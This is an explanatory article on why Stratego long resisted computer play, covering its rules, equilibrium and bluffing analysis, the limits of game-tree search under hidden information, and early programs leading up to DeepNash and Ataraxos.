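# Why Stratego resisted AI for so long, and what changed

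## How Stratego is played, and the game theory needed to follow the story

Stratego is a board wargame for two players, each commanding 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. Each player tries to find and capture the other's Flag. The game descends from L'Attaque, which Hermance Edan patented in France in 1909. A Dutch company registered the name Stratego in 1942, and an international federation now runs a yearly world championship.

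Computer programs played Stratego badly for a long time. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) judged that existing programs barely reached amateur level. Their own program, DeepNash, built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached human expert level that year. Ataraxos, built by a team from four American universities, reached superhuman level in 2025, when it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, dates the work's publication in the journal *Nature* to 30 September 2026.

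A machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Stratego took until 2025, even though it has no dice and its rules fill about two pages of the publisher's booklet. Both the delay and what changed have a great deal to do with the information hidden from each player.

### Board, pieces and battles

The board is a grid of ten by ten squares. No piece may enter the two lakes in the middle, each two squares by two, which leaves 92 usable squares and three narrow lanes between the armies. Before the first move each player fills the nearest four rows with 40 pieces, in any order, with the printed side turned away from the opponent. This arrangement is the player's setup, and more than 10^33 different ones are possible. The pieces are the same for both sides:

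| Rank | Piece | Number per side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Marshal | 1 |
| 9 | General | 1 |
| 8 | Colonel | 2 |
| 7 | Major | 3 |
| 6 | Captain | 4 |
| 5 | Lieutenant | 4 |
| 4 | Sergeant | 4 |
| 3 | Miner | 5 |
| 2 | Scout | 8 |
| 1 | Spy | 1 |
| none | Bomb | 6 |
| none | Flag | 1 |

Red moves first, and the players take turns moving one piece. Most pieces move one square forwards, backwards or sideways, but Bombs and the Flag never move. A player attacks by moving onto a square that an enemy piece occupies, and both players then reveal the two pieces. The lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. A winning attacker takes the square, while a winning defender stays where it is. Attacking is always optional under the publisher's rulebook, Jumbo's *Stratego Original*.

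Rank does not settle every battle. The Spy loses to every other movable piece, except that it captures the Marshal if it attacks first. A Bomb destroys anything that attacks it except a Miner, which removes the Bomb and moves into its place. Scouts have no special strength in battle, but they can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line and attack in the same move, so players use them to identify enemy pieces. Only a Scout can move two or more squares at once, so a move that long reveals what it is. Jumbo advises sometimes moving a Scout a single square to hide its identity.

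A player wins by capturing the Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move. The opponent usually runs out of moves by losing every movable piece, but can also have pieces left that are blocked in by their own Bombs. If neither side can move, the game is a draw.

Competitive play adds rules against stalling. Under the two-square rule, a piece may not cross the same line between two squares on more than three consecutive turns of its owner. The continuous-chasing rule covers longer pursuits. Sokota and colleagues define a chase as an unbroken run of turns in which one player threatens an enemy piece by moving next to it and the other moves that piece away. The chaser may not make a threat that repeats a position from earlier in the chase, unless the move returns the piece to the square it has just left. Gravon's *The more squares rule*, written for users of an online games site, is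 slightly stricter because it counts every position since the last battle. Under either version, whether a move is legal depends on the history of the game as well as the board, so a program has to keep a record of past positions. On Strategus, the site that hosted the 2025 match, a game also ends in a draw after 200 consecutive moves, 100 by each player, without an attack.

### What one exchange gives away

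Suppose that early in a game, before any battle, Blue moves a front-row piece one square forward. Going by the rules alone, Red knew before the move only that it was one of 40 pieces, with a 6 in 40 chance of being a Bomb and a 1 in 40 chance of being the Marshal. Bombs and the Flag can't move, so 33 candidates remain. The chance that the piece is the Marshal rises to 1 in 33, and the chance that it is a Scout rises from 8 in 40 to 8 in 33. If the piece had moved two squares, Red would have known it was a Scout. People playing on a physical board have to work out and remember these facts. Perolat and colleagues gave them to DeepNash as part of the information it received about each position.

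Red now attacks the piece with a Captain. It turns out to be a Major, so the Captain leaves the board. Red has lost material but knows for the rest of the game that this piece is a Major, and can go after it with a Colonel, the General or the Marshal at no risk from the Major itself. Blue has learned that one of Red's four Captains is gone.

A few turns later, five of Red's pieces have moved and 35 have not. Blue moves the Major next to one of the 35. Red has room to move this piece away, and could attack with it, but instead moves a piece on the other side of the board.

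The rules don't exclude any candidate here, because no player has to attack or retreat. If Blue treats every legal arrangement as equally likely, the chance that the piece is a Bomb is 6 in 35, or about 17%. Blue can do better with a guess about Red's habits. Of the 35 candidates, 28 can move, and the other 7 are six Bombs and the Flag, which always stay where they are. If Red would leave a movable piece next to a Major only one time in four, the 28 movable candidates count as 7, and the chance of a Bomb rises to 6 in 14, or about 43%. If Red is calmer and would leave a movable piece there three times in four, they count as 21, and the chance is 6 in 28, or about 21%.

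A probability distribution like this over the hidden pieces, given everything seen so far, is called a belief. Stratego is awkward because the belief depends on how the opponent plays, and the opponent can take that into account when choosing how to play. Red may leave a Scout beside the Major so that Blue mistakes the Scout for a Bomb.

### Strategies, payoffs and learning

Game theorists call Stratego an imperfect-information game, meaning a player must act without knowing something the opponent knows. Chess is a perfect-information game because both players see the whole position.

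At setup, Blue placed the Flag on one of two squares, left or right, and a Bomb on the other. Red has one movable piece left, which is not a Miner and can reach either square. If it attacks the Flag, Red wins. If it attacks the Bomb, it is removed, and Red loses because it has no other movable piece. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, one player's gain equals the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Full Stratego is also zero-sum if a draw counts as 0 for both players.

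A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each legal move in each situation a player can be in. For example, if Red has one attacker left and two squares to choose from, part of Red's policy might be to strike left 70% of the time and right 30%. A situation includes only what the player has seen, so Red's choice cannot depend on where the Flag really is. A strategy that chooses at random with fixed probabilities, like Red's, is called a mixed strategy. Strong Stratego players need mixed strategies from the start, when they place their pieces. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos encloses its Flag in Bombs about two-thirds of the time and otherwise leaves it less protected, so an opponent who finds a cluster of Bombs late in the game cannot be sure that the Flag is behind them.

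A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by being the only one to change. In the endgame, this means Blue hides the Flag on each side half the time and Red strikes each side half the time. If Red does this, Blue wins half the games wherever it hides the Flag, so Blue cannot gain by changing, and the same goes for Red.

If Blue starts hiding the Flag on the left 60% of the time, a Red player who notices can strike left every time, winning 60% of games and losing 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 per game. That 0.2 is Blue's exploitability, the amount a strategy loses, relative to equilibrium play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. If Blue hides the Flag on the left with probability p, the exploitability is |2p − 1|, which is zero when p is one half and rises to 1 when Blue always uses the same side.

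Anyone can find the equilibrium of such a small game by hand, but in Stratego a program has to learn its way towards one. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, without being shown the right move. If it strikes left and wins, it will strike left a little more often next time. In self-play, a program learns from games against itself, here by playing both the hider and the attacker many thousands of times and adjusting both as it goes. Neither DeepNash nor Ataraxos learned from records of human games.

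### Why programs aim for equilibrium

The case for equilibrium as a target is a short piece of algebra. Write u(r, b) for Red's average result when Red uses strategy r and Blue uses strategy b. Let r\* and b\* be an equilibrium pair, and let v be the result when they meet, so that u(r\*, b\*) = v. Blue cannot gain by switching from b\* to anything else. In a zero-sum game, a switch that does not help Blue does not hurt Red, so

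u(r\*, b) ≥ v for every b.

Red cannot gain by leaving r\* either, so

u(r, b\*) ≤ v for every r.

A player who uses r\* with the red pieces therefore averages at least v, and with b\* and the blue pieces averages at least −v. Over equal numbers of games with each colour, the player's average result is at least zero. This guarantee holds against every strategy, even if the opponent has studied the player's strategy. If there are several equilibria, the player does not need to know which one the opponent prefers.

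John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has such an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Stratego with the 200-move rule is finite, because each battle removes at least one of the 80 pieces and the rule limits the number of moves between battles. The guarantee that equilibrium play gives a player depends on there being two players with opposed interests. With three players, or with partly shared interests, an opponent can change strategy, gain nothing and still hurt another player.

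A guarantee of "at least zero on average" still allows equilibrium play to lose individual games, sometimes to poor opponents. Perolat and colleagues give the example of Celsius1.1, an older program that occasionally beat DeepNash by attacking early with a high-ranking piece. The gamble usually failed, but they would not necessarily expect such losses to disappear even if DeepNash played an exact equilibrium.

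Equilibrium play also doesn't take as much as it could from a weak opponent. If Blue hides the Flag on the left nine times in ten in the earlier endgame, an equilibrium Red, who strikes each side half the time, wins half the games and averages zero. A Red player who always strikes left wins 90% and averages 0.8. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), which presented DeepNash to a general audience, says that the worst win rate of perfectly unexploitable play would be 50%, reached only against a similarly perfect opponent. The 50% is right if draws count as half a win and the players share the colours equally. The second part is too strong as a general rule, because Blue in this example is far from perfect and still breaks even against an equilibrium Red.

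Equilibrium play still punishes mistakes that are bad against a sound opponent, regardless of what that opponent has noticed. Putting the Flag in the open on the front row is one, and marching the Marshal into a row of unmoved pieces for no reason is probably another. A Stratego game of several hundred moves has room for many such mistakes, so a program can beat weak players heavily without studying them. DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against each of the older programs it met, although it had trained against none of them.

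A player could instead try to learn an opponent's habits and exploit them. Always striking left earns Red an extra 0.8 a game against the Blue player who favours the left, until Blue notices. But this strategy has an exploitability of 1, because Red loses every game once Blue puts the Flag on the right. That makes it too risky against a strong human who is looking for patterns. Perolat and colleagues argue that a strategy built for the worst case is typically a good choice against people in two-player zero-sum games.

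Nobody can directly check how close a program for full Stratego has come to a Nash equilibrium. Measuring its exploitability means finding the opponent best suited to beat it, and Perolat and colleagues call that computation intractable even as an aid to training. A long match against an expert who is free to look for weaknesses is a rough substitute, because it can expose a weakness but cannot prove that there are none. If self-play training settles at a point where neither side can improve against the other, that point is by definition a Nash equilibrium, but self-play as described so far does not guarantee that training will settle. In the two-square endgame, once Red learns to strike left, Blue learns to hide on the right, and Red then learns to strike right.

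## Why hidden pieces and bluffing break ordinary game search

Game programs were strong long before self-play became practical, because they could search. A chess program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers, and continues for as many turns as time allows. This gives a tree with the current position at the root. The program can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stops early and scores each position it has reached, for example by adding up the pieces. It then works back towards the root using a rule called minimax, which gives each earlier position the lowest of the values directly below it if the opponent is to move, and the highest if the program's own side is to move.

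Suppose a program is choosing between two moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between replies worth +3 and −1 to the program. After the second, the replies are worth +1 and +2. The opponent will pick the reply worst for the program, so the first move is worth −1 and the second +1, and the program plays the second.

Go needs a different version of this search, because it has many more legal moves and the number of stones is a poor measure of who is winning. The program that won in 2016 used Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the moves that have looked best so far and averages the results of the lines it has tried. Neural networks suggested the moves and valued the positions. The principle was still to look ahead, value the positions found, and pass those values back up the tree.

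All of this relies on a position having one value, whatever happened earlier, with a small exception for repetition rules. Chess programs even store the values of positions in a table and reuse them when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Choosing a move is then simple in principle. Sokota and colleagues describe it as picking the move that leads to the most valuable position, and there is no need to randomise.

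### The same board can have different values

A Stratego program cannot specify the position at the root of its search tree, because the identities of most of the opponent's pieces are hidden. Averaging over many guesses at those identities would solve this, but a harder problem would remain.

Two Stratego games can have the same pieces on the same squares but differ in what Red knows. In one, Blue's Marshal has fought a battle, so Red knows where it is, while in the other Red has never seen it. The second game is better for Blue, because Red may blunder into the Marshal or waste turns avoiding some other piece. A table that stores one value for each board position would give both games the same number.

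Sokota and colleagues go further. The value of a decision in such a game depends on how both players will act later, as it does in chess, but also on how they have acted so far and on what they would have done with different pieces. What Blue would have done with other pieces matters because Red can't see Blue's piece and has to judge it by asking which pieces Blue would have moved in this way. For example, Blue gains more by moving a Scout like a Marshal if Blue really does move Marshals that way.

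In a thesis on Stratego programs, Schoenmakers (2021) describes minimax as ill-suited to hidden information and reports that programs based on it have played the game poorly.

### A small bluffing game

The dependence is easiest to see in a game small enough to solve by hand. An earlier battle has revealed one of Red's Colonels. Blue has a hidden piece nearby that is equally likely to be strong enough to capture the Colonel or too weak, and only Blue knows which. Blue can threaten the Colonel by moving the piece next to it, or do nothing.

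If Blue does nothing, the score is 0. If Blue makes the threat, Red can retreat or stand. If Red retreats, it loses ground and time, so Blue gains 1. If Red stands, Blue gains 3 with a strong piece and loses 3 with a weak one. The game is zero-sum. The numbers are invented and real players have more options, but some version of this choice comes up often in Stratego.

Blue should always threaten with a strong piece, because Blue earns more than 0 however Red replies. The two remaining unknowns are the probability b that Blue bluffs by threatening with a weak piece and the probability f that Red retreats from a threat.

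Start with Red. Strong and weak pieces are equally common, and Blue threatens with all of the strong ones and a share b of the weak ones. A threat therefore comes from a strong piece with probability 1/(1 + b). Retreating costs Red 1. Standing costs, on average,

3 × 1/(1 + b) − 3 × b/(1 + b) = 3(1 − b)/(1 + b).

Red loses the same amount on average by standing or retreating when 3 − 3b = 1 + b, which means Blue bluffs half the time. Only at that rate can both players have no reason to change strategy. If Blue bluffs less often, Red should always retreat, but then Blue should always bluff. If Blue bluffs more often, Red should always stand, but then Blue should never bluff.

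A bluff earns Blue 1 when Red retreats and loses 3 when Red stands. If Red retreats a fraction f of the time, a bluff averages f − 3(1 − f) = 4f − 3. Blue will be content to mix bluffing with doing nothing only if both have the same average score. Doing nothing scores 0, so 4f − 3 = 0 and f is three quarters.

At equilibrium, Blue always threatens with a strong piece and bluffs with half of the weak ones, and Red retreats from three in four threats. A strong piece earns Blue ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, a weak one earns 0, and the average is 0.75. The table gives Blue's result for other bluffing rates, assuming Red notices the rate and makes the best reply.

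| How often Blue bluffs with a weak piece | Share of threats that are real | Red's cost of standing | Red's best reply | Blue's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 3 | Retreat | 0.5 |
| One time in four | 80% | 1.8 | Retreat | 0.625 |
| Half the time | 67% | 1 | Either | 0.75 |
| Three times in four | 57% | 0.43 | Stand | 0.375 |
| Always | 50% | 0 | Stand | 0 |

One of the researchers behind Ataraxos described the difficulty of bluffing to Zewe: "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it." A player who never bluffs gives up a third of the available value, and one who always bluffs gives up all of it.

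At equilibrium, Blue's weak piece averages 0 whether or not it makes the threat, so Blue gains nothing from the bluffs themselves. Bluffing helps Blue's strong piece, which averages 1.5 instead of the 1 it would get if Blue never bluffed, because the possibility of a bluff keeps Red from retreating every time. The value of threatening with a strong piece therefore depends on what Blue would have done with a weak one.

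### What goes wrong when a program searches this game

A program that passes values up a tree and plays the best move cannot find this strategy, even if it is given the correct equilibrium values, because the strategy depends on how often Blue bluffs and the values don't specify that. With a weak piece, threatening and doing nothing are both worth 0, so the program may break the tie arbitrarily, say by always choosing the first move on its list. If that move is the threat, Blue bluffs every time, and an observant Red can push Blue's average from 0.75 down to 0.

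Red has the same problem. Suppose Red's program has reached the position after the threat and correctly believes that two threats in three are real. Retreating loses 1. Standing loses 3 two times in three and gains 3 one time in three, for an average loss of 1. Any mixture of the two therefore looks equally good in that position, but not in the whole game. If Red always retreats, Blue can bluff every time and average 1. If Red always stands, Blue can stop bluffing and average 1.5, since every strong piece now gains 3. Red holds Blue to 0.75 only by retreating exactly three times in four. Red can't work out that frequency from the position alone, because it depends on how Blue could have chosen differently earlier.

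A chess program can safely forget how it reached a position and start its search afresh. Perolat and colleagues make the same distinction more formally, saying that taking the single best decision at each turn is enough in a game of full information but theoretically unsound when information is imperfect.

Something close to the small game happened when DeepNash played people online. In one game, it chased an opponent's Colonel with a hidden Scout. DeepNash had already lost its General, so the only piece it could still have that would beat a Colonel in an ordinary battle was the Marshal. Perolat and colleagues report that the human player mistook the Scout for the Marshal, tried to lead it into an ambush by the Spy, and lost the Spy. In another game, the opponent lost a Colonel by attacking DeepNash's hidden Marshal, apparently taking it for a weaker piece, a mistake that makes sense only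 against a player who sometimes bluffs.

### Counting the setups

The small game has two possible hidden pieces, and a few lines of algebra solve it. For full Stratego, the number to start from is the number of possible setups. There are 40! ways to place 40 distinct pieces on 40 squares (40! is 40 × 39 × 38 and so on down to 1). But swapping two Scouts changes nothing, and neither does swapping two Bombs, so the count has to be divided by the number of ways to rearrange each group of identical pieces among themselves. In the order of the table of pieces, from Marshal to Flag, that gives

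Ordinary game search starts from a known position, but a Stratego player can't see which of the opponent's pieces is which. Each side has 40 pieces, some of them identical, so the number of possible opposing setups at the start of the game is 40! / (1! × 1! × 2! × 3! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 5! × 8! × 1! × 6! × 1!), or about 1.4 × 10^33. That is far too many for a program to search each one separately.

That counts only one player's setups. The two players choose independently, so there are about 2 × 10^66 pairs of setups. Perolat and colleagues give 10^66 possible deployments "for each player", but that figure matches the number of pairs.

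Stratego is usually compared with Texas hold'em, the form of poker that researchers have studied most, in which each player holds two private cards from a pack of 52. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, and one player's possible Stratego setups outnumber them by a factor of about 10^30. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives 1,624,350 ways of dealing two players their private cards. The possible pairs of Stratego setups outnumber those by a factor of about 10^60, the ratio quoted in Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022). Some accounts compare 10^66 for Stratego with 10^3 for poker, but the first figure counts both players' setups and the second counts only one player's hands.

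Most of the 10^33 setups are too bad for any sensible player to use. A program could give those very low probabilities, but many others would remain. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash can produce billions of setups. A program facing a stranger can't be sure which unusual setups to rule out.

Battles and moves reduce the number of possible arrangements as a game goes on, though more slowly than one might expect. Late in a game, Blue might have ten hidden pieces left: the Flag, three Bombs, two Miners, two Scouts, a Captain and the Marshal. If none of them has moved, Red faces 10!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 151,200 possible arrangements, over a hundred times the number of hold'em hands. If four have moved, the Flag and Bombs must be among the other six, which leaves 10,800 arrangements.

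A poker program can list every hand the opponent might hold and keep a probability for each. The strongest poker programs did this for both players at once, using public belief states, which combine the public facts with the probabilities of all the private hands. Sokota and colleagues point out that such methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A list of possible hands in Texas hold'em has 1,326 entries, but a list of possible Stratego setups would have about 10^33, too many for any computer to store.

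### What the size of the game tree measures

Articles about Stratego usually quote the size of its game tree, which Perolat and colleagues put at 10^535 states, against 10^360 for Go and 10^164 for no-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. These figures don't rank games by difficulty when information is hidden, though people often read them that way.

The poker figure comes from an exact count by Johanson, who found 6.3 × 10^164 game states in the two-player version that an annual competition for poker programs had used since 2010. Johanson defines a game state as one possible sequence of deals and bets, as recorded by an onlooker who could see all the cards.

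The Stratego figure can only be an estimate. Schadd (2011), in *Selective Search in Games of Different Complexity*, shows how such an estimate is made. In a database of 4,500 games between people, the average game lasted 318 turns, counting each player's turns separately, with 22 legal moves per turn. It also included 30 captures involving unknown pieces, each with about seven possible outcomes. These averages give a game tree of 22^318 × 7^30, or about 10^452. The result is very sensitive to the length of the game. With 381 turns instead of 318, the same formula gives about 10^537, close to the published figure. The 63 extra turns make the tree 10^85 times larger, but they probably don't make the game harder by anything like that factor.

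The tree also counts every route to the same position separately. Schadd's upper limit for the number of different Stratego positions is 10^115, far below the tree's 10^452. A chess program can avoid repeated work by evaluating each position once, however it was reached. In Stratego, a program largely loses this advantage because the moves leading to a position give evidence about the hidden pieces.

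Poker is the clearest case of a game tree growing without the game becoming much harder for a player. In 2009 the competition used a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) of $2 and gave each player $400. From 2010 the big blind was $100 and each player had $20,000. Each player still had 200 big blinds, so the game was practically the same, but with much finer steps between possible bets. By Johanson's count, this increased the tree from 1.4 × 10^51 states to 6.3 × 10^164. Johanson doubts that a program with $20,000 gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet.

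The amount of information hidden from each player hadn't changed. Johanson also counted information sets, each of which groups all the game states that look identical to a player. Dividing the number of states by the number of sets gives about 990 for both the 2009 game and the later one. That is the number of two-card hands an opponent could hold once a player has seen seven of the 52 cards, two in hand and five on the table (45 × 44 / 2 = 990). The corresponding number for Red's first move in Stratego is 1.4 × 10^33. This ratio is a far better indication of why poker methods fail in Stratego than the gap between 10^164 and 10^535. Ordinary search works for Go, which has a much larger game tree than hold'em but a ratio of exactly one.

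Computer scientists also measure a game's difficulty by how the work of solving it grows with the size of the board. A thesis at Utrecht University, *The computational complexity of Stratego perfect strategy*, proves that Stratego with every piece visible is EXPTIME-complete. Roughly, this means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. With hidden pieces, the game is at least as hard. Such results describe the worst case on ever larger boards, so they don't settle how well a program can play on the usual ten-by-ten board.

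### Long games and late results

Tree size does reflect one real difficulty, the length of the game. According to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, the average chess game takes around 40 moves and the average Stratego game more than 380. A chess move usually means a turn by each player, so it is probably fairer to compare about 80 turns with 380. Programs seem to play longer games than people do. In the comparison published with DeepNash, Perolat and colleagues put Stratego at about 1,000 turns, and the training run for Ataraxos included 208 billion moves and 163 million finished games, or nearly 1,300 moves a game.

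Looking ahead covers very little of that. With 22 legal moves per turn, a full search ten turns deep has about 2.7 × 10^13 lines, before allowing for what the hidden pieces might be. Chess programs skip most lines by proving that they can't affect the choice of move, and a Stratego program can skip some too. But ten turns give each side only five moves, and most pieces need three to get from their own front row to the enemy's.

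Learning from results is slow for a related reason. A self-play program in its simplest form gets a single result, at the end of the game, for several hundred decisions of its own. Suppose Blue sacrifices a Scout on turn 40 to discover that a certain piece is the General. The discovery may decide the game on turn 700, when Blue's Marshal traps the General. Or Blue may lose for some unrelated reason, and the good sacrifice is recorded in the training data as part of a loss. Perolat and colleagues describe this as having no obvious link between action and outcome. Such accidents average out over enough games, but the program needs a great many games because each result is shared among so many moves.

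Hidden information is easier to handle in hold'em because a hand has only four rounds of betting before the players get new cards. A Stratego piece hidden on turn 5 can still be hidden on turn 500, and everything its owner has done with it in between is evidence of what it is.

### What a secret is worth

A program that stops its search after ten turns must score a position in which most pieces are still hidden, so it needs a way to weigh the value of pieces against the value of hidden information. Stratego players face the same problem whenever they consider an attack, because winning a battle reveals the winning piece. Even an ordinary move reveals some information. According to Physics Today, DeepNash sometimes left certain pieces unmoved, which kept its opponent unsure of what they were.

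Schadd's own program gave each piece a value in points, such as 400 for the Marshal, 300 for the General, 175 for a Colonel, 140 for a Major and 100 for a Captain, and added 30% while the piece stayed hidden. A hidden Marshal therefore carried a bonus of 120 points, more than the value of a Captain.

In one game, DeepNash had lost a Major and a Colonel, while its human opponent still had every piece from Major upwards. But DeepNash had located the opponent's Marshal, General, one Colonel and two Majors, and had revealed none of its own remaining pieces. By Schadd's values, DeepNash was 315 points behind, counting only the pieces from Major upwards and ignoring secrecy. The 30% bonus for secrecy reduces the gap to 63 points. DeepNash's network rated the position at 0.403 on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, which Perolat and colleagues translate as a winning chance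 of about 70%. DeepNash won, but one game can't show that the estimate was right.

In a second game, DeepNash could have captured a Captain with its General, but its policy gave that move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues think it was probably protecting the General's identity. By Schadd's values the capture is worthwhile, because it wins 100 points and gives up the General's bonus of only 90. A human expert might well side with DeepNash, because once Red knows which piece is the General, Red's Marshal can chase it safely.

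Changing the percentage would not fix the problem, as the small bluffing game shows. Let p be the probability, before any threat, that Blue's piece is strong. If Red could see the piece, Blue would threaten only with a strong one, Red would retreat, and Blue would average p. If the piece is hidden and p is at most two thirds, Blue can bluff just often enough that two thirds of its threats are real, and it averages 1.5p. Hiding the piece is then worth p/2. If p is above two thirds, Blue can threaten every time, Red does best to retreat, and Blue averages 1, so hiding the piece is worth 1 − p.

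With p at one half, as before, secrecy is worth 0.25 points. Its value peaks at one third of a point when p is two thirds and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because hiding a piece gains nothing if Red has already worked out what it is. So the right bonus for a hidden piece depends on what the opponent believes about it, and that belief can change with every move, including moves by other pieces.

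## Stratego programs before deep learning, up to about 2015

People could buy a computer opponent for Stratego long before any program played the game well. The publisher Accolade released one in 1990 for the Amiga and MS-DOS, with five skill levels from sergeant to field marshal. One reviewer found it extremely challenging, but another recommended it to beginners and warned that experts might find it too easy.

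Hobbyists and students wrote most of the better-known later programs. A yearly tournament for these programs drew about six entrants and allowed five seconds per move, according to Schadd. Probe won the Computer Stratego World Championship in 2007, 2008 and 2010, and Master of the Flag won it in 2009. Five more programs came from a contest that an Australian university computer club ran in 2012.

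When Perolat and colleagues tested these programs against DeepNash a decade later, the Australian entries sometimes broke the rules against repetition. Demon of Ignorance, an open-source Java program, occasionally failed to produce a legal move. Raising its thinking-time setting improved its results only up to level 8.

University researchers also worked on Stratego. In 2001, Treijtel and Rothkrantz built a player in which several software agents negotiated each move, and in 2006 Stengård compared search techniques. Mets's *Monte Carlo Stratego* (2008) studied random sampling. Schadd's estimate of the game tree's size uses counts of turns, moves and captures from Sander Arts's 2010 thesis, *Competitive Play in Stratego*.

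### Guess, search and average

A programmer with a good chess-style search can adapt it to Stratego with little extra work. The program randomly assigns each hidden enemy piece a rank that fits the known facts, so a piece that has moved never becomes a Bomb. It searches the resulting position as if both players could see every piece, and records a score for each legal move. Then it makes a new guess and searches again, perhaps a few hundred times. Finally, it plays the move with the highest average score.

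Researchers call this perfect-information Monte Carlo search, and they call each guess a world. It avoids listing 10^33 setups, because a few hundred random worlds are often enough for a fair average. But the average measures how good a move would be if both players could see every piece, which they can't in Stratego.

Suppose Red's Major is close to two hidden Blue pieces. Red knows that one is a Captain and the other a Bomb, but not which is which, and the Captain can't escape. Red can move the Major to the square next to both pieces and attack one of them next turn. Or Red can first attack one with a Scout, which will lose either way but reveal which piece is the Bomb. Moving the Major would block the Scout's only line of attack, so Red has to choose now. Under Schadd's piece values, Red gains 100 points by capturing the Captain, loses 140 by hitting the Bomb with the Major, and loses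 10 by sacrificing the Scout.

| Red's plan | Score if the left piece is the Bomb | Score if the right piece is the Bomb | Average of the searches | What Red can really expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step the Major forward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Scout first | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In every world the search examines, the Captain's position is known, so the Major always attacks the right piece and scores 100. Scouting therefore looks like a waste of 10 points, and the program moves the Major forward instead. On the next turn, the Captain's position is still unknown in the real game, so attacking either piece scores an average of (100 − 140)/2 = −20. The program's best option is to leave both pieces alone and score 0.

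The program has assumed that it will know the right answer by the time it needs it. If P(w) is the probability of world w and u(a, w) is the score of action a in that world, the search computes the right-hand side of

max over a of Σ P(w) u(a, w) ≤ Σ P(w) max over a of u(a, w),

where it may choose a different action in each world. A real player can't tell the worlds apart and has to pick one action for all of them, which gives the left-hand side. The difference between the two sides, 100 points here, is what the missing information is worth. A search that already counts those 100 points as its own has no reason to pay 10 for them. Frank and Basin, who analysed the error in bridge in 1998, named it strategy fusion.

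The method also misrepresents what the opponent knows. In the bluffing game of the previous section, Blue could threaten a Colonel with a hidden piece that was either strong or weak. If Blue is a program of this kind, it knows its own piece, so that piece is the same in every world, and the simulated Red can see it too. With a weak piece, the simulated Red always stands and the threat scores −3, so the program does nothing and scores 0. With a strong piece, the simulated Red retreats and the threat scores 1.

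Such a program never bluffs. Against a Red player who notices this, it averages 0.5, while the right mixture would average 0.75. More guesses can't help, because they vary only Red's pieces. For the same reason, the search doesn't penalize revealing a piece in battle, so programmers added bonuses for secrecy by hand.

### Treating an attack as a roll of the dice

Schadd's program at Maastricht University instead left hidden pieces unknown until the search reached an attack on one of them, then treated the result like a roll of the dice. The search tree has a chance node there, with one branch for each rank the piece could have. The node's value is the average of its branches' values, weighted by their probabilities. This extension of minimax, called expectimax, dates from 1966.

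The probabilities come from counting. In Schadd's example, the opponent has eight unknown pieces: a Flag, a Bomb, a General, two Colonels and three Captains. If the piece under attack has already moved, it can't be the Flag or the Bomb, so it is the General with probability 1/6, a Colonel with probability 2/6 and a Captain with probability 3/6. Suppose the program attacks it with a Colonel. By material alone, it loses 175 points to the General, breaks even against a Colonel and gains 100 from a Captain, so the attack is worth

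1/6 × (−175) + 2/6 × 0 + 3/6 × 100 ≈ +21.

Chance nodes can correct the mistake about scouting. In the example with the Major, the search now evaluates the blind attack without using the Bomb's location, and gives it the true value of −20. If the Scout goes first, its battle is the chance node, and the search can choose the Major's target after the result. This plan correctly scores 90, provided the program updates the odds for one piece when the other's rank is revealed.

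Chance nodes make the search tree much larger. Chess programs save a lot of work by dropping a move as soon as they find one reply that makes it bad, but one bad outcome of a dice roll isn't enough to reject a move, because the other outcomes may make up for it. Star1 instead keeps an upper limit on the average score of a chance node and updates it after each outcome. Suppose a chance node has four equally likely outcomes, scores can run from −10 to 10, and the node matters only if it is worth more than 5. If the first three outcomes score 2, 4 and −8, the node can't be worth more than (2 + 4 − 8 + 10)/4 = 2, so the program can skip the fourth. Star2 tightens the limit by first trying a single reply to each outcome.

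In *CHANCEPROBCUT* (2009), Schadd, Winands and Uiterwijk reduced the search further by accepting a small risk of error. Their program first runs a search two turns shallower and uses the result to predict the range in which the deeper score will probably fall. It skips the deeper search if no score in that range could affect the choice of move. On 500 test positions searched nine turns deep, one setting reduced the number of positions searched from 1.46 billion to 357 million. The moves it chose were worse by a quarter of a point on average, on a scale where a Scout is worth ten.

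Saving search work made almost no difference to the results of games. Schadd played the new program against the old one at 18 settings, with 6,000 games for each and one second per move. The new program won 51.0% of the 108,000 games. It won 50.1% at the setting that had saved three quarters of the work, and 51.9% at its best setting. In the test positions, each additional turn of depth multiplied the work by about five, so saving three quarters of it let the program search a little less than one turn deeper. These programs probably needed other improvements more than deeper search.

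Chance nodes don't produce bluffs either. The search still returns one best move, and Schadd concedes that the approach doesn't produce mixed strategies, which a player might need to conceal information. Schadd suggested varying the probabilities at the chance nodes to make the program at least harder to predict.

### Rules from a world champion

Vincent de Boer, a computer science student in Delft, won a third Stratego world championship in 2007 and completed a master's thesis that year on a program called Invincible. De Boer told the university newspaper, Delta, that chess requires players to look as far ahead as they can, while the challenge in Stratego "centers on thinking backwards" (*Stratego, the art of war*, 2007). De Boer described a game that depended on finding the Flag among seven remaining pieces, where a wrong first guess meant losing. After spending the remaining time reviewing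 moves that had seemed odd, De Boer made an educated guess and won.

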